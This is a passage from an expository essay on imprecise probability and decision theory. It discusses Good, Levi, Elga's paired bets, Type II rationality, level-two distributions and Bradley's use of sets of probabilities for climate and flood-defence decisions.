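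In the coin example, waiting can have four outcomes, since the person may buy or refuse after either result. If the probability of E is 0.75, buying only after heads is worth 0.20, buying after both results 0.15, never buying 0, and buying only after tails −0.05. Buying at once is worth 0.10, which is within this range, so waiting and buying at once are both allowed.

This guarantee is weaker than Good's original theorem because it still allows people to pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele doubt that a theory of imprecise belief can do better. A rule that ranks all options but violates the independence axiom, such as Gamma-maximin, can require people to pay to avoid information, while a rule that leaves some options unranked can permit this without requiring it.

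### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga objects to permitting either choice when expected utilities overlap. He imagines someone whose probability for a proposition H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and who knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. The first bet loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

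If *p* is the probability of H, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which ranges from $12.50 down to −$5. The second has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars, which ranges from −$7.50 up to $10. A rule such as E-admissibility therefore allows a person to refuse either bet when it is considered on its own. But a person with a sharp probability would refuse the first only if *p* were at least 0.6, and the second only if *p* were at most 0.4, so they would never refuse both. Elga's figures are correct, and he could have built a similar pair of bets for any range, however narrow.

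He holds that refusing both is irrational, because the person can see beforehand that accepting both would leave them $5 better off whatever happens. He admits that he has no further argument for this premise. Levi rejected it, holding that a person need not use the same probability function in two separate decisions.

Elga lists the rule in Good's 1952 paper among those that allow someone to refuse both bets. He had said the same of a version of Gamma-maximin, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Someone who follows that version and looks ahead knows that, after accepting the first bet, they would accept the second to secure the $5. If they refused the first, they would refuse the second too and gain nothing. They therefore accept both. Good's generalisation of Wald is the same kind of rule, so the correction should apply to it as well.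 However, as Elga notes, the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid information.

For the more permissive rules, an obvious remedy is to choose among the four plans for both bets at once. Accepting both is worth $5, which is more than refusing both under every probability function, so E-admissibility and maximality exclude refusing both. Both rules allow the other three plans. Accepting only the first bet is best if *p* is below 0.4, accepting only the second is best if *p* is above 0.6, and accepting both is best in between.

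Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She planned to refuse the first bet and accept the second, and has now refused the first. The second bet now offers her the same gains and losses as it would if nobody had offered her the first. If she could rationally refuse it in that case, Elga sees no reason why she may not refuse it now. Sally does not mind breaking a plan, and she loses nothing by reconsidering.

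Defenders of resolute choice, the view that a person should sometimes carry out an earlier plan even when it no longer serves their current preferences, answer that people who keep such plans do better. Sally's own beliefs support this answer, because keeping to her plan avoids the one combination she knows to be inferior. Elga can still ask why that should influence her when she decides on the second bet, since she has already decided on the first. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to each choice separately or to a whole course of action. Sharp probabilities make this question less pressing only because they favour the same plan at every step.

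Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his principle about sequences of choices. Sud (2014) says that most critics likewise dispute one of Elga's requirements for a decision rule, but argues that a rule for imprecise beliefs can satisfy them all.

Elga's conclusion also covers only perfectly rational people, and he allows that his argument does not apply to theories of how less than ideal people should act on imprecise beliefs. Good started from what actual people can and cannot judge, so much of his case could hold even if Elga were right about ideal people.

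### Type II rationality

Good's practical answer was to stop narrowing a range when more thought would take more time and effort than it is worth, and then to use a single value inside the range. This applies Type II rationality, which takes the time and effort of thinking into account. Suppose the person with the £4 ticket settles on 0.45 for rain and buys. By their own judgements, their largest expected loss is £1. Without new evidence, an evening spent thinking harder about the probability could at most save them that £1 by showing that they should refuse the ticket, and most people would value the evening more.

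Deciding whether to think further is itself a decision under uncertainty, which could lead to an endless regress. The regress stops here because the stakes are too small to justify an evening's thought, even if it were certain to change the choice. If the ticket cost £400,000 and paid £1 million, further thought could save £100,000. The person would then need some idea of how likely it is to help, and might have only a wide range for that probability too.

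The single value has to come from one probability function in the set, and taking the midpoint of each range separately does not ensure this. In the football example, the midpoints are 5/12 for a win, 3/8 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which add up to 23/24. A supporter who sold a ticket on each result at those prices would lose money whatever happened. In his errata, Elga credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that people who follow the midpoint rule do not always bet like people with sharp probabilities.

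Someone who picks one function and keeps to it avoids both troubles above. If that function assigns H a probability of 0.45, Elga's first bet is worth $3.75 and the second $1.25, so the person accepts both. In Seidenfeld's case, they wait for the coin and buy at the lower price if the ticket is still worth it. But a person who switched functions, using 0.65 for the first of Elga's bets and 0.35 for the second, would refuse both. Type II rationality gives a reason not to switch, since reopening a settled question takes effort. Elga excluded that reason by assuming that reconsidering takes Sally no effort.

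Elga also objects to any rule that turns a range into exact betting odds. If someone with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, he sees no point in refusing to call their probability 0.45. This objection is weaker against Good than against the midpoint rule, because Good does not claim that the evidence requires 0.45. For him the value is a convenience, and the person can try other values from the set to see whether the choice changes.

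When the choice does change, Good's answer does not address the difficulty. Suppose the person considering the £400,000 ticket has thought for as long as was worthwhile and still puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. Any value above 0.4 favours buying, and any value below it favours refusing. Type II rationality can justify ending the inquiry there, but it gives no reason to use 0.45 rather than 0.35.

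## What an imprecise belief expresses, and its use under deep uncertainty

The person with the £400,000 ticket may or may not have a reason to use 0.45 rather than 0.35, depending on what their range of probabilities expresses. Perhaps they have a sharp degree of belief in rain, say 0.42, but know it only roughly. One of the two choices then fits their beliefs better, and they could find out which by examining those beliefs more closely. Or perhaps they know exactly what they believe, and the evidence about the weather does not support any sharp number. In that case only new evidence could narrow the range.

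The same question arises for beliefs about the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Many people could not say whether this is more or less likely than getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 0.75.

### Hidden numbers and missing evidence

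Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that Bayesians often confuse these two situations. His opponents were strict Bayesians, who hold that a rational person uses a single probability function in any given decision. They can easily accept ranges, because no measurement of someone's beliefs is perfectly exact. On this hidden-number reading of a range, each function in the set is a hypothesis about the person's real degrees of belief, and only one can be correct.

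On Levi's own reading, the person may use any probability function in the set to calculate expected utilities, and none is the correct one. People can still be wrong about their own beliefs, since they may misjudge which functions their set contains. But Levi thought that even a superhuman reasoner should not always have sharp beliefs. Someone may decline to give a number out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary given the evidence.

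The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly argued that sharp beliefs are the wrong ideal, not merely one beyond human powers. In his view, a person with an exact probability for every hypothesis is not "giving evidence its due".

The urn with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones shows how the readings differ in practice. Suppose someone makes the common choices, betting on red rather than blue, and then on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". If they have a hidden precise probability for blue, the first choice is best only if that probability is at most 1/3, and the second only if it is at least 1/3. One of the choices is therefore a mistake unless the probability is exactly 1/3, in which case they have no reason to prefer either bet in each pair.

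Levi, who used the same urn with black in place of blue, held that neither choice is a mistake. Both bets in each pair are E-admissible, so the person may choose between them on other grounds, such as which has the higher minimum expected value. He added that the case changes if the person makes both choices at once. A bet on red and a bet on "blue or yellow" together pay out exactly once, whatever the colour of the marble, and so do a bet on blue and a bet on "red or yellow". The pair of choices that looked cautious then has no advantage over the opposite pair.

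### Which reading was Good's?

Writers usually attribute the hidden-number reading of imprecise belief to Good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the view that a precise probability function sits in a black box at the core of a person's mind, and the person has only indirect access to it. Levi called it the "black box" reading, after the metaphor in Good's 1962 paper. But Good's black box was the calculus of probability, which could be outside the person, so the name is weak evidence that Good believed in hidden numbers.

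Some of Good's other remarks are better evidence. In 1971 he described most subjective probabilities as "belonging only to some interval of values", which suggests that each has a value somewhere inside its interval. In his example of the three meals, the diner had a real preference for steak over chicken that was too slight to notice. Good also liked to regard subjective probabilities as estimates of logical ones, but what they estimate need not be a number if, as Keynes held, logical probabilities are only partially ordered.

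On the other side, Good wrote in 1971 that it is often convenient to forget the inequalities and "simply use precise estimates". The encyclopedia takes this as a sign that the precise function may be only a device for calculation, and finds similar hints in the 1962 paper. But the remark doesn't settle whether a correct value exists, since people can pick a convenient one either way. Good's theory gives stronger support to the view that the function is only a device, because it derives the bounds, the discernments and the tests for consistency from the judgements without using the hidden number.

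Levi mentions in a footnote that someone might calculate as if there were a hidden number without believing in one, but he sets this view aside because it leads to the same decisions as believing in one. By that standard, Good's habit of settling on one value puts him at odds with Levi, whether or not he believed the mind holds a hidden number. His 1952 rule, gamma-maximin, is harder to classify, but it fits Levi's reading better than Good's usual practice does because it uses the whole set of probabilities and recommends the two cautious bets on the urn.

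### From intervals to a normal distribution

In 2003, Good proposed replacing intervals because he thought their ends "too arbitrary". Someone who gives rain a range of 0.3 to 0.6 treats 0.30 as possible and rules out 0.29, although they are unlikely to feel any difference between the two. They also treat the ends of the range the same as the middle, although they probably find the middle values more plausible.

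The choice of endpoints can matter more as evidence comes in. Suppose someone knows almost nothing about a hypothesis and gives it a range of 0.01 to 0.99, or about −20 to 20 decibans. Evidence worth 10 decibans raises the lower end to −10, a probability of about 0.09. If the lower end had been 0.001, the same evidence would have raised it only to about 0.01. If the range had run all the way from 0 to 1, the log-odds would have been unbounded, and adding 10 decibans would have left the range unchanged. This is awkward for Levi, who thought maximally indeterminate judgements were sometimes rational.

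Good's alternative was to give the log-odds a normal distribution, or bell curve. He chose log-odds because they can take any value, positive or negative, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and odds cannot be negative. A person can fix the curve with two judgements, a lower quartile and an upper quartile, where they think the value has one chance in four of falling below the first and one chance in four of exceeding the second. Good called the resulting probabilities of probabilities "level two", to avoid confusion with Type II rationality.

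Weights of evidence can have normal distributions too. Suppose a juror weighs evidence of motive and of opportunity, which Good thought roughly independent. The juror's quartiles are 4 and 8 decibans for motive, and 1 and 7 for opportunity. The middle values, 6 and 4, add to 10. The distances from the middle to the quartiles, 2 and 3, combine as √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The table compares the result with adding the lower quartiles together and the upper quartiles together, and gives the corresponding probabilities for someone who starts at even odds.

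| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive (decibans) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Opportunity (decibans) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum under the normal model | 6.4 | 10 | 13.6 |
| Sum of the ends | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Probability under the normal model | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Probability from the sum of the ends | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The ranges mean different things. If the ends are true limits, the total must lie between 5 and 15. Under the normal model, the total has an even chance of lying outside 6.4 to 13.6. The difference in width between the two methods' ranges grows with the number of pieces of evidence. With ten pieces, each with quartiles 2 decibans either side of the middle, the quartiles of the total are only 6.3 decibans either side of its middle, while adding the ends gives a range of 20 decibans either side.

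The narrower result requires the juror's errors to be independent, which is a stronger condition than independence of the evidence. Good allowed for dependent evidence by judging each new weight given the evidence already used. But a juror who tends to overrate evidence of guilt will probably overrate both motive and opportunity. If the two errors always rise and fall together, the distances add, and the quartiles become 5 and 15. Good noticed that different jurors may misjudge the same evidence by different amounts, and wanted experiments on this. His model also needs experiments on how one person's errors are correlated.

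### The return of a single number

A distribution over probabilities has an average, so Good's proposal seems to restore the sharp degree of belief he had avoided. In the juror's case, the average probability of guilt is about 0.86, lower than the 0.91 in the table because an error of 10 decibans down from the middle changes the probability much more than an equal error up. For a single bet, only the average matters. A ticket that pays £1 if the accused is guilty has an expected value of about 86p, as it would for someone with a sharp probability of 0.86.

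Good could reply that the average is no more exact than the quartiles used to calculate it. If the juror's quartiles for opportunity were 0 and 8 instead of 1 and 7, the average would fall to 0.84. The juror may be unable to say which pair is right, and a further distribution over the quartiles would have quartiles of its own. Type II rationality gives a reason to stop adding levels when another would make too little difference to be worth the effort.

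He could also say that the spread is still useful after someone has worked out the average. Suppose the ticket costs 80p. The average is high enough to justify buying, but the distribution gives about a 23% chance that the value is below 0.80. Someone deciding whether to think further needs this kind of figure, and a plain interval doesn't provide it. So if the person can judge the quartiles, the model helps with the question that Type II rationality left open in the case of the expensive ticket.

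These replies do not bring Good closer to Levi. Someone who acts on the average has one probability for each proposition, so any two propositions can again be ranked. For the urn, a symmetric level-two distribution centred on 1/3 would make bets on red and blue equally good, leaving no reason for the cautious choices. The 2003 model returns to ordinary Bayesian decisions and adds a record of how unsure the person is about the inputs. Good defended it as "an adequate compromise between realism and mathematical convenience", which again leaves open whether there is a hidden number to be unsure about.

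Others have since proposed similar models. In *Representing credal imprecision*, Lassiter (2019) proposes hierarchical Bayesian models as an alternative to sets of probabilities, drawing on their use in cognitive science. These models put probability distributions over the parameters of other distributions.

### Flood defences and the climate

Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the relevant probabilities. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends sets of probabilities for such cases in his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, and discusses their use in climate policy. For example, engineers have to design flood defences before anyone knows how often floods will occur. Climate modellers offer probabilities, but Bradley doubts that these reflect the real chances, at least for particular regions and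 distant dates.

He describes a scale that Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai devised for what scientists can report. At best, scientists can give a full probability distribution for a quantity such as rainfall. Failing that, they may be able to give upper and lower limits, or only the order of magnitude of a change, or only its direction. At the bottom of the scale, they know nothing useful. A set of probability functions can represent each of these states of knowledge. If scientists know only that rainfall will increase, the set contains every probability function that gives a decrease a probability of zero.

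Suppose a town can build a wall for £10 million that would prevent £100 million of damage in an extreme flood, and that the evidence puts the probability of such a flood during the wall's life between 0.05 and 0.30. The wall's expected net value is then between −£5 million and £20 million. A second design gives the same protection for £12 million. Its expected value is lower than the cheaper wall's under every probability function in the set, so the town should reject it. But the set does not determine whether the town should build the cheaper wall or nothing, because the wall's expected net value is positive under some functions and negative under others.

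Bradley accepts this kind of result. He thinks that under severe uncertainty, rationality may only rule out some options, and that looking for the best one on weak evidence is a mistake. He calls his conclusions about such decisions largely negative. Good would probably have tried single values and found that the choice changes at 0.10, so the town would learn from either method that its evidence does not settle the matter.

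Bradley and Good have different reasons for using a range. Bradley, like Levi, wants beliefs to be only as definite as the evidence allows. The town's planners could know their own minds perfectly and still not know how local rainfall will change. Good's point about the effort of thinking also matters little here, because so much is at stake.

Good did contribute to the methods that Bradley uses. Levi lists Good's papers of 1952 and 1962 among earlier work on upper and lower probabilities and the sets of probabilities behind them. Walley named Good among the writers who had especially influenced him in the preface to his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely credits that book with making the term "imprecise probability" popular. Bradley considers both Levi's decision rule and the more permissive one that Walley favoured.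 For the evidential argument, Levi named other predecessors, including the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, all critics of Bayesianism.

### When experts disagree

In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi also gave an argument that applies when experts cannot agree. He maintains that people need indeterminate probabilities to defend a change in their prior probabilities without begging the question. Suppose an engineer gives a flood a prior probability of 0.1 and a colleague gives it 0.5. The engineer assumes they are right if they judge the dispute by their own prior, and has already conceded if they adopt the colleague's. They can instead suspend judgement by admitting both priors to their set of probability functions while they look for reasons to prefer one.

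Levi also admits every weighted average of the two functions, because he regards each average as a possible way to resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an average can fail to preserve something both sides agree on. Suppose both engineers treat floods in two distant towns as independent. One gives each flood a probability of 0.1, and so gives both together 0.01. The other gives each 0.5, and so both together 0.25. An equal average gives each flood 0.3 and both together 0.13, but independence would require 0.09. Under this average, a flood in one town is evidence of a flood in the other, which neither engineer believes.

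### The case for sharp forecasts

A defender of sharp probabilities can answer that the town must still either build the wall or not. If it builds nothing, it acts as if the probability of a flood were at most 0.10, and a planner who states a number at least opens that assumption to criticism. Sharp forecasts also let others measure forecasters' accuracy and learn whom to trust.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it "more probable than not" that people would build a machine far beyond any human intellect within the twentieth century, as quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. This comparison sets a lower probability of one half and no upper limit short of certainty. Nobody had built such a machine by the end of the century. Under Good's logarithmic scheme for paying forecasters, a forecast of 0.51 would have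 done about 0.1 decibans worse than one of 0.50, and a forecast of 0.99 about 17 decibans worse. Good's comparison is compatible with both 0.51 and 0.99, so it does not show how far wrong he was.

Scores are most useful when there are many similar forecasts to check. Weather forecasters make one every day, but a forecast of the climate in 2080 can be checked only once, and today's decisions about the climate cannot wait for the result. The argument from scoring is therefore weakest under the deepest uncertainty, though a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions may still be informative.

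A sharp probability function can also represent more ignorance than its critics sometimes allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a tennis example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. A spectator knows that the players in one match are about equally good, and that in another match one player is much better, but not which. A spectator with sharp probabilities may give the player who serves first a 0.5 probability of winning in both matches, which seems to hide the difference.

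The difference appears when the same players meet again. Suppose the better player in the uneven match wins 90% of the time, and the forecaster thinks each player equally likely to be the better one. If the first server wins, the forecaster raises that player's probability of winning the next match from 0.5 to 0.82, whereas in the even match it stays at 0.5. Good's normal curve represents the uneven match less well, because it is centred on even odds and so gives the most plausibility to nearby values, which the spectator can exclude.

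Levi could accept this calculation and still ask what evidence supports giving each player exactly an even chance of being the better one. If the spectator allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 that the first server is better, the first server's probability of winning ranges from 0.26 to 0.74 before the first match, and from about 0.65 to 0.88 after winning it. This spectator also learns from the result, but never has to treat ignorance about the players like knowledge that a coin is fair.
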